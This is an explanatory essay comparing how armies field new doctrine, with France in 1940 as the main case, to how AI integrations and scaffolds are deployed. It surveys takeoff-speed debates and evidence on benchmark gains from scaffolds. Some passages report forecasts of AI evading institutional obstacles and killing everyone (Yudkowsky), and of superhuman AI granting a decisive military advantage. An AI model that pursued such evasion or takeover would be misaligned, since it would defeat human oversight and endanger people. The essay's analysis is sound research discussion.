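# How fielding armies differs from deploying software integrations of AI models

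## Fielding an army and deploying an AI integration

Armies field a new weapon or way of fighting when they get it into units that have the equipment, training and supplies to use it. Firms deploy an AI integration when they make it available for real use. An integration consists of a trained AI model, its connections to data, tools and the users' work, and its scaffold (often called a harness), which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. In both cases, the parts can exist for years before somebody combines them well, and the combination can do things that the separate parts could not.

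Armies have sometimes won sudden victories through such a combination, using weapons their enemies also had. AI models already in wide use might likewise become suddenly more capable once someone builds a better integration around them. The question is whether the effects would come faster than in war, spread more widely, or arrive less abruptly.

### France in 1940

The German conquest of France in May and June 1940 prompts the question. In *Cavalry to Computer*, an essay in The National Interest on seven centuries of change in warfare, the American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich argues that British and French armoured forces were roughly equal to Germany's in size and quality. Both sides also had modern aircraft and radios, yet Germany won in six weeks. Krepinevich attributes the victory mainly to doctrine, an army's agreed way of organising and using its forces and weapons together.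 Between the wars, the German army had developed an operational concept for using the new systems as one force and built the organisation to carry it out, above all the panzer (armoured) division.

Historians dispute how far anyone planned this. In a study that Robert Citino reviews in HistoryNet's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, Karl-Heinz Frieser argues that the German army never planned the campaign as a blitzkrieg and that its armoured thrust through the Ardennes forest was a desperate gamble. Citino objects that a campaign of daring, surprise and top speed still looks like blitzkrieg, whatever its planners intended. Ernest May, as Venable reports in *Paralysis in Peer Conflict?* (2020), stresses the Allies' failure to anticipate the Ardennes thrust.

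The dispute strengthens the premise about weapons. May (2000), in *Strange victory*, rates the German forces as measurably inferior to those of France and its allies, even in tanks, and Frieser credits German command and doctrine rather than German armour. Hardware therefore cannot explain the result. It is less certain how much doctrine contributed compared with luck and Allied error, and a single campaign is not enough to separate the three.

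Krepinevich finds as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century and says each has four elements. Technological change creates new possibilities, such as better engines and radio. Systems development turns these into working equipment in significant numbers. Operational innovation is a new way of fighting with that equipment. Organisational adaptation creates the units and chains of command that can fight in the new way (the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls an organisation's capacity for such change its organisational capital). All four elements are necessary, and together they often raise an army's combat potential tenfold or more. In Krepinevich's cases, the major armies all acquired the new technology fairly quickly, and those that fell behind had usually failed to develop the new concepts and adapt their organisation.

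The Battle of Cambrai in November 1917 is his example of an early and incomplete attempt. The British attacked with nearly five hundred tanks and with aircraft, and tried to coordinate them by wireless. They broke the German lines on a twelve-kilometre front within hours. But tanks broke down, the wireless sets were unreliable, and the British command had not planned how to exploit such a rapid breakthrough. Such cases make it plausible that success requires all four elements. They are weaker evidence of how often the four elements lead to success, because Krepinevich picked his revolutions for their large gains, which leaves out any army that assembled all four and gained little.

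Most of these transitions were slow. Navies took roughly half a century to move from wood and sail to steel hulls and turbines. Developing nuclear weapons, along with their missiles, doctrine and organisations, took about fifteen years. In Krepinevich's account, the recognition that warfare has changed comes suddenly. Technical and organisational changes add up until, over some brief period, soldiers see that their old measures of strength no longer hold. The German way of fighting in 1940 drew on some twenty years of development. The French army had changed remarkably little after watching the campaign in Poland, and it learned how effective the German methods were during six weeks of fighting.

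### The steps of fielding

The United States Army writes down its fielding procedures, which makes the steps easy to follow. Not every army has been so methodical. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of May's *Strange Victory*, the German army of the late 1930s was still "a network of improvisations".

According to the Army Force Management School's *How the Army Runs Primer 2020* (2020), planners begin with a concept of how the force will fight and derive from it the capabilities the force will need. They then look for solutions under eight headings. One is materiel, which covers new equipment, and the other seven are doctrine, organisation, training, leadership and education, personnel, facilities and policy.

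Where the solution includes equipment, the army has to accept it. Under the U.S. Army's *AR 700–142* (2013), since replaced, a system qualified for full release only if it was safe for soldiers, had passed its tests, met its performance requirements, and had parts and maintenance available where soldiers would use it. A system that fell short could receive a conditional release, and its managers then had three years to meet the remaining conditions.

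The army next assigns the equipment to particular units. Under the same regulation, each unit received the final fielding plan six months before the equipment. Preparations start much earlier. For test and measurement equipment, the U.S. Army's *TB 11-6625-3263-25* schedules the plan for issue about three years before the first delivery to a unit, and the agreements with the receiving command 12 to 24 months before fielding.

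In training, crews first learn their equipment and then learn to fight alongside other crews. The second stage takes longer and matters more to a doctrine that depends on units working together. The German advantage in 1940 came largely from this stage. According to Citino's review in HistoryNet, the German army had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators as the French. German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while French units usually needed at least two or three days. Both armies had radios, so the difference came from the people using them and from a command system that let German officers on the spot choose their own methods.

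Supply has to keep pace with all this, since a tank needs fuel, ammunition and spare parts wherever it goes. Exercises then test everything together against a mock enemy and expose failures while they still do little harm.

Fielding has two official milestones. As defined in *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, from the American Defense Acquisition University (DAU), a system reaches initial operational capability when some of the units due to receive it have it and can employ and maintain it. It reaches full operational capability when all of them can. The joint definition that the Department of Defense cites states that the unit must have adequate training, equipment and support, so a tank in a depot does not count toward either milestone. The Army approves many changes each year that it will not complete for several years, according to The Field Grade Leader's *Force Integration*, and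 its planners have to coordinate stationing, manning, training and equipping throughout.

The last step is battle. An army can hold full operational capability for years without anyone knowing how well it would fight a real opponent. But militaries can also recognize the value of a change without a war. Krepinevich points out that navies accepted the change from sail to steel and turbines in peacetime.

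### The steps of deployment

AI developers follow no common regulation of this kind and their practices vary, but they usually do the work in a similar order. One example is an integration that checks a company's invoices.

Its developers first write the scaffold, which sends the model an instruction, an invoice and a list of tools, such as one that searches the company's order book. If the text the model returns contains a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a finished answer or the scaffold reaches its step limit. A model does not by itself carry notes from one job to the next, so the scaffold stores them and supplies them when a later invoice calls for them. The code and written instructions contain much of what an army would write into doctrine and then drill into crews, such as who checks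 what and in which order.

The developers then test the integration on old invoices for which they know the right answers, compare its score with the previous version's, and look for damaging errors such as approving the same payment twice. These tests serve the same purpose as an army's acceptance trials and some of the same purposes as its exercises.

To release a model, the developer puts the tested version on servers, where every customer with access can call it. Many developers use a staged rollout, in which they release a change to a small share of users first, then widen or withdraw it depending on what they observe.

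Before a released integration can check invoices, each customer has to connect it to its own order book and accounts and decide what it may read, what it may change, and which payments need a person's approval. The customer's security staff may want to examine the connection, and someone may have to tidy the records first. Of all the steps in deployment, this one is most like equipping a unit, because it has to be done again for each customer.

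Once the integration is in use, employees give it real invoices and act on the results. Meanwhile, the developers continue revising it, with no fixed end. They study its failures, change an instruction, a tool or the model itself, and test it again.

The delays come at different points in the two sequences. An army usually completes its units, training and supply before it fights, and most of its effect comes only in battle. A developer can build the scaffold, test it and release it once for everybody. Some customers may then benefit the same day, while others spend months setting up connections and permissions. In deployment, the adoption lag, which is the time between something becoming available and a given user benefiting from it, can therefore vary greatly between users.

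### What counts as a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has a method for measuring jumps in technology, which it calls discontinuities. The procedure in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* starts from a metric and its record values over time. Researchers fit a trend, normally linear or exponential, to the progress so far. For each new record they work out how many years the old trend would have needed to deliver the same gain, and they subtract the years that actually passed. For a linear trend:

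*discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate per year − years elapsed*

If the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units and progress had been running at 2 units a year, a new record of 800 units is a gain that would have taken 100 years on the old trend. Subtracting the five elapsed years leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of ten years or more as substantial and one of a hundred or more as large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when a researcher judges it to be a clear departure from an established trend, rather than a point that misses a line through noisy data. Overdue progress does not count, so if a metric stands still for a century and then rises at once by the amount expected over that century, the discontinuity is zero.

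Across 38 metrics, AI Impacts (2015) found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons, each produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century in at least one metric. AI Impacts looked for metrics that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it says the results give only a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

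Whether a technology shows a sudden jump in progress can depend on the metric. AI Impacts' *Methodology* includes two possible metrics for the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton: how much it could clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, and how much users cleaned with it per day. The first measures ability, or what a system can do when someone sets it up properly, and the second measures effect, or what people get done with it. A jump in one need not bring a jump in the other. Nuclear weapons were some seven thousand years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, yet AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, on admittedly weak evidence. Penicillin did not cause a jump of even ten years in the trend for American deaths from syphilis.

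The whole collection shows the same pattern. Sixteen metrics of product features, such as ship size, contained 73 of the 88 substantial discontinuities, while six metrics closer to a product's main purpose contained two. Six metrics is a small sample, but the difference gives some reason to expect single features to jump more readily than the performance that users care about.

This calculation is poorly suited to the campaign of 1940, because France and Germany fought only about once a generation, too seldom to establish a dependable trend, and an army's ability is largely hidden between wars. The ability of AI integrations is easier to measure, since developers can run each version on the same test tasks. Their effect is harder to observe because it depends on what happens inside the organisations that use them.

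### Speed, spread and sharpness

Three terms describe how a jump in ability turns into an effect. The definitions are this reference's own.

- **Speed** is the time from a working integration or doctrine to half of its eventual effect. A shorter time means a faster effect.
- **Spread** is the breadth of the effect across users, places and tasks. An effect with a wide spread is diffuse.
- **Sharpness** is the largest share of the total effect that arrives within one short period, such as a month. The figure means little unless the period comes with it.

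The German breakthrough of 1940 began on a narrow front, but it decided what happened elsewhere. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?*, the French won a tactical victory at Gembloux in Belgium on 15 and 16 May, in the biggest tank battle fought up to that time. They could not exploit it because the Germans had already broken the front at Sedan.

A simple example shows the difference between speed and sharpness. Suppose that 100 adopters of equal size all gain the same benefit from an integration, and that each gets the full benefit as soon as it adopts. If all 100 adopt in one month, the whole effect arrives in that month, and sharpness on a monthly count is 100%. If their adoption lags are instead spread evenly over 50 months, two adopters join each month, so 2% of the effect arrives each month and half of it has arrived after 25 months. Sharpness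 is then 2% on a monthly count, or 24% on a yearly one. The two cases differ only in their adoption lags, with the same integration, jump in ability, eventual effect and eventual spread.

An effect can also be both slow and sharp. If all 100 adopters prepare for 40 months and then start together, half the effect takes longer to arrive than with the even lags, but all of it arrives in a single month. An army that trains for years and then attacks is close to this case. Germany formed its first panzer divisions in 1935, nearly five years before its six-week campaign in France.

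The even lags in the example give a smooth result only because the adopters are equal and their benefits simply add up. If one adopter accounts for 40% of the total benefit, sharpness is at least 40%, however the others behave. A threshold also produces a jump. If nobody benefits until 60 of the 100 have adopted, and two adopt each month, nothing happens for 29 months, 60% of the effect arrives in the thirtieth, and the rest follows at 2% a month.

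Force in war often works this way. An attacker who masses enough of it at one point can break a line that the same force, spread along the front, could not. The historian Adam Tooze, in *Germany's new form of war*, says that Germany was only barely superior in the air in 1940, largely because it committed its entire air force to the opening assault at very high risk. A company with an invoice checker, by contrast, gets most of the benefit whether or not other companies have one. An integration that negotiates orders between companies would be more like the massed air force, because it is of little use until enough trading partners have connected to it.

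## Three views of what software changes

Hardly anyone has directly compared fielding an army with deploying an AI integration. The three views here come from two related debates, one about how abruptly AI will progress and the other about how new technologies spread through firms and armies. Most of the writers discuss AI as a whole, and several discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a single integration.

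### Faster and sharper

An army cannot copy a trained radio operator, so Germany had to train each one it had in 1940. A developer with one working integration can start a copy on any server with room for it, and the copy immediately has all the original's skills. If training is what makes fielding slow, a good integration could operate almost everywhere soon after it first works.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known statement of this view. He argued that obvious limits "hobbled" the models of the time, so they achieved much less than their underlying ability allowed. They had no long-term memory, could use few tools and lost track of long tasks. He called removing such limits "unhobbling". Some of it is extra training, and much of the rest is integration work. He compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a bright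 employee five minutes into a new job, who has not yet read the company's documents or talked to the team but will be quite useful in a month.

Aschenbrenner expected three changes to turn the chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker". Developers would give the model the background that a new employee picks up, teach it to keep working on one problem for the equivalent of weeks or months, and let it use a computer as a person does. The resulting agent would join calls, message colleagues, use the company's existing software and complete large projects alone. He thought this might not require a base model much better than GPT-4, which already had most of the raw ability. These changes, which he called "unhobbling", play a role in his forecast similar to that of doctrine in Krepinevich's account of 1940.

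In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he argues that firms have to change their workflows and build connections before they can benefit from the weaker integrations, tedious labour that he calls "schlep". A drop-in worker would need much less of it. He finds it plausible that the schlep will take longer than the unhobbling, in which case many firms will still be installing weaker integrations when the drop-in worker arrives. Economic value would then jump in a "somewhat discontinuous" way, which he likens to a sonic boom. He expects this effect in the web version of the chapter, but in the full document he writes only that it might happen.

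Slow adoption of an early, weaker integration makes the later jump from a drop-in worker larger. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 firms would gain 40 units from an early integration or 100 from a drop-in worker. If 20 firms a year install the early integration, 40 firms have it after two years, and together they gain 1,600 units out of an eventual 10,000. If the drop-in worker then appears and every firm adopts it within a month, the remaining 84% of the gain comes in that month. If all 100 firms had already installed the early integration, only 60% would have come in that month.

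Aschenbrenner's argument relies most on copying when he discusses AI research. He writes that a laboratory could teach one AI researcher and then make as many copies as its computing power allowed, rather than train 100 million researchers separately. The copies could share what they knew, and he thinks they could fit a decade of improvements in AI methods into a year. The developer is also the adopter, so no outside customer has to reorganise first. He accepts that regulation and social choices could slow adoption in medicine or law, but he expects automated researchers to remove most of the remaining technical obstacles.

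He also lists reasons for delay. If AI can do 70% of a researcher's job, the other 30% soon limits the pace, and the last 10% may be especially hard to automate. He guesses this would add a couple of years. He thinks the most important bottleneck is limited computing power for experiments, and he considers an overnight transformation implausible. He allows that unhobbling might stall, leaving the world with expert chatbots instead of expert co-workers.

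Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, extended the argument from workers to whole organisations in January 2025. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines Google with a million copies of its best engineers, including their judgement and unwritten know-how. A firm could spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, so it could afford to train the original far more deeply than any human employee. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

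Patel discusses a question from the essayist Gwern Branwen: why don't the best corporations clone themselves and take over every market? Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, and nobody can copy people. The same limit applied to a panzer division, whose effectiveness depended on habits that an enemy could study but not copy. In Patel's automated firm, AI workers could be copied, and the copies would pass everything they learned back to a central AI, which would send out improved copies. An army organised this way could teach every crew in the evening what any one crew had discovered that morning.

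Even so, Patel does not expect every kind of learning to speed up equally. Plans made inside a firm need an outside test of whether they work. In a market economy, profits and losses provide that test, which he describes as slower but unbiased. He is also describing firms run by AGI, and he gives his sketch only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

Both writers expect the effect to be concentrated at first. Aschenbrenner expects it to start inside a few laboratories, and he thinks that AI much more capable than people would probably give whoever held it a decisive military advantage. Patel expects automated firms to grow much larger than today's because their copies could coordinate so easily, though he does not think a single firm must take over the whole economy.

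Both arguments assume the easy adoption they are meant to predict, which weakens them. A drop-in worker is easy to adopt by definition, but an invoice checker that still needs tidy records, permissions and somebody to answer for its errors is not yet a drop-in worker, however able its model may be. Even human remote workers need accounts and supervision, and a thousand copies of one worker would all share the same blind spots. The case is most convincing for work already done entirely on computers, inside an organisation that builds its own tools, and AI research is the clearest example.

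### Faster but smoother

Software is easy to copy, which also helps weak integrations spread. By the time a very good one exists, users may have had a slightly worse one for months, so they gain only the difference between the two. The overall effect would come quickly compared with fielding an army, but in many small steps.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the general case in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, where "takeoff" means the transition from today's AI to AI that transforms the world. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce and dispute its main passages. Christiano expects "merely very powerful" AI to change the world a great deal before incredibly powerful AI arrives. He makes this testable by predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

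Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now. The participants call this a "slow" takeoff only in contrast to an even faster one. Christiano stresses that a slow takeoff means larger effects sooner, because they begin before the strongest systems arrive.

Christiano's main reason is that developers look for ways to make technology more useful and take the easy ones early, which leaves few large gains to find later. The usual counterexample is human evolution, since humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees with fairly similar brains. He replies that evolution was not selecting for those achievements. A trait can improve suddenly when nobody is aiming at it, but he expects usefulness to improve more steadily because developers aim at it directly.

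AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses similar reasoning to argue that copying can amplify a jump in progress that has some other cause but is unlikely to create one. Almost every product takes much less effort to reproduce than to develop, especially software, so if that were enough to cause jumps, they would be very common. A developer who writes an excellent audio player can copy it to millions of machines, but on each machine it replaces a player that was only a little worse. People are also in no hurry to switch, since they already have something that works.

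AI Impacts also considers technologies that become valuable only beyond a threshold. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so bullet speed might jump while value for money hardly changed. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument with little evidence. The argument also depends on people seeing the threshold in advance, which most people in 1940 did not.

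People can also use a tool before it is capable enough to replace anyone. Drivers had computer navigation long before computers could drive, so self-driving cars will not suddenly improve navigation. Similarly, invoice-checking software can flag doubtful bills for a clerk for years before a company lets it approve payments. The clerk and the company get some of the benefit early, so there is less left to gain when the software can work alone.

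These arguments work well against the claim that copying by itself causes a jump, but less well against Aschenbrenner, whose sonic boom depends on most firms not yet having installed the slightly worse integrations that already exist. The audio player spreads gradually because "everyone already has" a fairly good one, but in the example of the 100 firms, only 40 had anything to replace.

AI developers can also choose to make progress smoother. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI says it wants to deploy less powerful versions first to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. It argues that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI and regulate it while the stakes were still fairly low. Meanwhile, OpenAI could correct its mistakes by revising its models frequently as people used them. An army with a new doctrine seldom gets that chance, since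 its first major battle may settle the war.

In its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to picture AGI as a single moment when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If progress worked like that, developers could only rehearse for the moment and treat current systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to justify. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one in a series of increasingly useful systems, which lets developers learn how to make each system safe by watching people use the one before it.

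This explains a policy, but it is weak evidence that progress will be smooth whatever developers do. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in releasing its products. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in the 2025 statement. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the statement subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

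The policy also has limits. The 2025 statement allows for testing some future models in controlled settings or giving them only to trusted users, and the public would then miss some of the intermediate versions. In a 2026 essay on its website, OpenAI says it will unilaterally withhold further scaling (building models with ever more computing power) as needed, which would slow the whole series of models.

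The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions usually come first but denies that they have nearly as much effect. He points out that the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a predecessor that almost did so an hour earlier. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, became good enough to start replacing other ways of finding them only with its second version, AlphaFold 2. He also cannot think of a cryptocurrency that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions. He picked these examples to make his point, so they show that such jumps happen but not how often.

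Yudkowsky also doubts that institutions would let weaker AI do much. He argues that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so a system that designs one in an hour would change little. He expects growth of about 5% a year until AI becomes capable enough to get around such obstacles. In his main forecast, it then kills everyone. Like Aschenbrenner, he expects weak systems to be adopted slowly and a strong one to have a sudden effect.

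According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Smooth progress could also be very quick. In the model described in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Even if that share rose steadily, by about 2.2 percentage points a month, the change would be abrupt relative to the length of a working life. The forecast covers only what AI could do, though, and employers might take much longer to use it.

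### Slow and diffuse

On one view, software removes much of the delay in making and delivering a technology, and the remaining delay occurs in the organisations that adopt it. For example, a company can connect an invoice checker in an afternoon and still argue for a year about who may approve its payments.

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that developers build with them, and the adoption of those products. Each has its own pace. Methods may improve within months, while the large economic effects take decades. Even if a product is free online to everyone, people need time to change their habits and learn what can go wrong. Organisations and their rules usually take longer to change. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal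 technologies, so they do not use "normal" to mean unimportant.

They expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in actual use. Such failures give hospitals good reason to be cautious, which slows learning. Developers need experience from real use to make a tool reliable, but they cannot get much of it until the tool is reliable enough to use. Self-driving cars improved slowly for this reason. OpenAI's loop of release and revision works best where an error does little harm and somebody notices it soon.

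Michael Horowitz found a similar division in war. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he explains the spread of military innovations by their financial intensity and the organisational capital they require. Financial intensity is how much an innovation costs, which depends on the unit price and on whether civilian uses of the technology help to pay for it. Adopters need organisational capital because they may have to change their recruiting, training and operations.

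An innovation that requires little money and little organisational change should spread quickly. When the main obstacle is money, rich states should adopt the innovation and keep their lead, but when the obstacle is organisational, younger and more flexible forces can overtake established powers. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and organisational change, and few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet Horowitz finds that it spread mainly among newer militant groups, while older groups with settled ways of operating tended not to adopt it.

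Most users of an AI integration face a low financial barrier, because they can pay for the model as they use it, while the developer pays to train it. Horowitz's theory therefore suggests that organisational capital will largely determine who benefits and how soon. Simple assistants should spread quickly, because they leave the organisation as it was. Integrations that reassign work and authority should favour young firms over old ones, much as a new way of fighting can favour a young army. In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, because it has many uses and is not itself a weapon.

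The theory is open to criticism because organisational capital is difficult to measure. Horowitz uses three indirect indicators: how much an organisation spends on experiments, how broadly it defines its main task, and how old it is. Age is supposed to matter because rules and vested interests accumulate, but a defeat can remove them. An analyst could date the German army of 1940 from the open rearmament of 1935, making it five years old, or from its Prussian predecessor, making it centuries old. The analyst could make that choice after seeing the result.

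Any broad judgement about flexibility carries the same danger. If analysts call an army flexible because it adopted an innovation, they cannot use its flexibility to explain the adoption. Horowitz's indicators are meant to avoid this circularity, since researchers can in principle record them before the adoption. But the indicators still leave room for judgement, and there have been too few major military innovations for a strong statistical test. The theory is more useful for identifying what to examine in an adopter than for calculating how many years adoption will take.

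Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe object that theories of military innovation concentrate on fairly narrow inventions, such as carriers and nuclear weapons. Their 2023 article *Engines of Power* examines general-purpose technologies, which are used throughout an economy. Using electricity as their main case, they argue that such technologies affect armies broadly and after a long delay. Part of the effect is indirect, because a more productive economy can supply its forces better. Militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the same technology gain the advantage. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow this pattern.

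Electricity entered armies through many uses at different times, with no single decisive event like the German campaign of May 1940, and its spread did not depend on the outcome of any one battle. If AI integrations resemble electricity, their military and civilian effects will both be diffuse, and a single breakthrough will be hard to identify even after large changes. The German campaign was sudden, but it relied on engines and radios that had spread in a similar way, through armies and civilian life over decades.

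Factory owners often had to rearrange their buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors, and the motors could not help plan the work. This is an important limit to the comparison with AI, because an AI agent might read a company's manuals, write the connections to its databases and train its staff. That is why Aschenbrenner expects the drop-in worker to need so little integration work. New firms built around AI could also take customers from established firms that will not reorganise, though the new firms would still need capital, licences and trust.

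Narayanan and Kapoor grant part of this. In late 2025 they published a statement of common ground with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters whose scenario *AI 2027* described a very rapid takeoff. Both sides agreed that AI would behave as a normal technology until developers built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if they built and deployed it soon. They still disagreed about how likely that was. The precedents of slow adoption are therefore most relevant to integrations that need people to reorganise around them, and much less relevant to an agent that could do the reorganising.

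### Where the views part

The three views overlap more on ordinary integrations than their forecasts suggest. Aschenbrenner agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that weak integrations take a lot of work to install, and AI Impacts agrees with Aschenbrenner that a very large improvement in software could spread fast. The three disagree about how widely people will be using one integration when a much better one appears, and about how far the better one can adapt itself to an organisation before the organisation changes.

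The table gives the predictions that follow from each view on five points. Some of them extend the writers' claims about AI in general to integrations.

| Point | Faster and sharper | Faster but smoother | Slow and diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gain | Removing a few limits makes existing models far more useful at once. | Each version is a little better than one already in use. | Test scores may jump, but gains in real work arrive piece by piece. |
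| Copies | One trained integration can work in millions of places, as far as computing power allows. | New copies replace slightly worse ones, so copying speeds up adoption without causing a jump. | Copies reach users quickly, but many users are slow to make full use of them. |
| Training | Copies inherit their skills, and adopters have little to prepare. | Users learn on weaker versions and have little to relearn each time. | People must learn new routines and organisations must change, which sets the pace. |
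| Feedback | Copies pool their experience quickly, though markets still test the results more slowly. | Frequent releases expose faults while the stakes are fairly low. | Feedback comes slowly in dangerous work, where caution limits early use. |
| Opponents | The first to succeed may gain a decisive lead before others can respond. | Rivals have versions nearly as good, so surprise is rare. | Rivals can obtain similar tools, and the better-organised ones pull ahead over years. |

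## How large a step a new integration gives

All three views assume that a better integration brings a gain worth spreading. A new doctrine can bring such a gain. In the military revolutions Krepinevich describes, combat potential often rose tenfold or more. If a new scaffold improved a model by only a few per cent, it would hardly matter how fast the copies spread. To measure the gain, researchers keep the model fixed, change only the scaffold, and run both versions on the same tasks.

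### Gains measured in training compute

An early attempt to put such gains on one scale came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which developers would have had to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

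1. Train a model with an amount of compute *C* and measure its performance, *p*.
2. Add the improvement and measure the new performance, *q*.
3. Estimate *C′*, the compute that would train a model to reach *q* without the improvement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Toolformer, a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so on those tests the tools helped more than a roughly 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

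Most of the improvements in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. The extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the survey covers much besides scaffolds, such as further training on cleaner data. It lists three kinds of scaffold but had enough data to estimate the gain from only one, agents that divide a task among copies of a model, keep notes and learn from their mistakes. On a programming test, these agents were worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute, but they used about 80 times the inference compute.

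Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single figure. They also warn that each gain applies only to a particular kind of test. A model with a calculator may do sums as well as one with 20 times the training compute, yet write no better than it did without the calculator. A tenfold compute-equivalent gain is therefore not the same as a tenfold gain in combat potential.

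AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years of past progress, and by that measure even these gains are modest. Suppose, for illustration, that leading developers use four times as much training compute each year. A fivefold gain is then worth about 1.2 years of growth in compute, and a twentyfold gain about 2.2 years. A ten-year discontinuity would take a roughly millionfold gain. The largest gain in the survey, more than 3,900-fold on a test of following instructions, is worth about six years, and it came from extra training rather than a scaffold. Training methods also improve every year, and counting that progress would reduce all these numbers of years. Because the underlying trend is so steep, an integration that greatly improves a model can still be a small discontinuity.

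### Evidence for large gains

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice between leading models. Some of the gaps they collect from public leaderboards are large. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing faults in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with a scaffold built for software work and 34% with a general-purpose one. GPT-5 solved 46% with the first and 12% with the second.

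Different teams built those scaffolds on different budgets, so the public scores do not show which component made the difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their minimal scaffold did not retry after an error or compress long records. The fullest one checked every step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier saved state. Moving from the minimal scaffold to the fullest raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5%, and those of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. On the same scaffold, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart.

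The gains from the scaffold are substantial, but the comparison with models is less informative because the researchers picked three models with nearly equal coding scores and three scaffolds that differed as much as possible.

The most striking gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by the test's organiser, ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard scaffold and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. In the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable.

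This kind of memory mattered more than the model's reasoning effort at each step. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score in the Standard scaffold at maximum effort.

In July, OpenAI had reported a similar gap for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 7.8% with the official scaffold, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% with OpenAI's own scaffold. That is nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI claims a tripling in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the two percentages may not be strictly comparable.

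### Evidence for small gains

Much of an elaborate scaffold may add nothing to a strong model's performance. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested this on MLE-bench, a collection of past machine-learning competitions. An agent has hours to build a program that makes predictions from data, and the researchers rank its result against the human competitors' results. They kept the model, hardware and time limit the same throughout.

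The study began with a scaffold in which the model could only write text. The model received a description of the data and wrote a complete program. The scaffold ran the program and returned any error message so the model could try again. The study compared this with a coding environment, where the model could open files, run code and look at the results itself. Access to the coding environment made the largest difference in the study.

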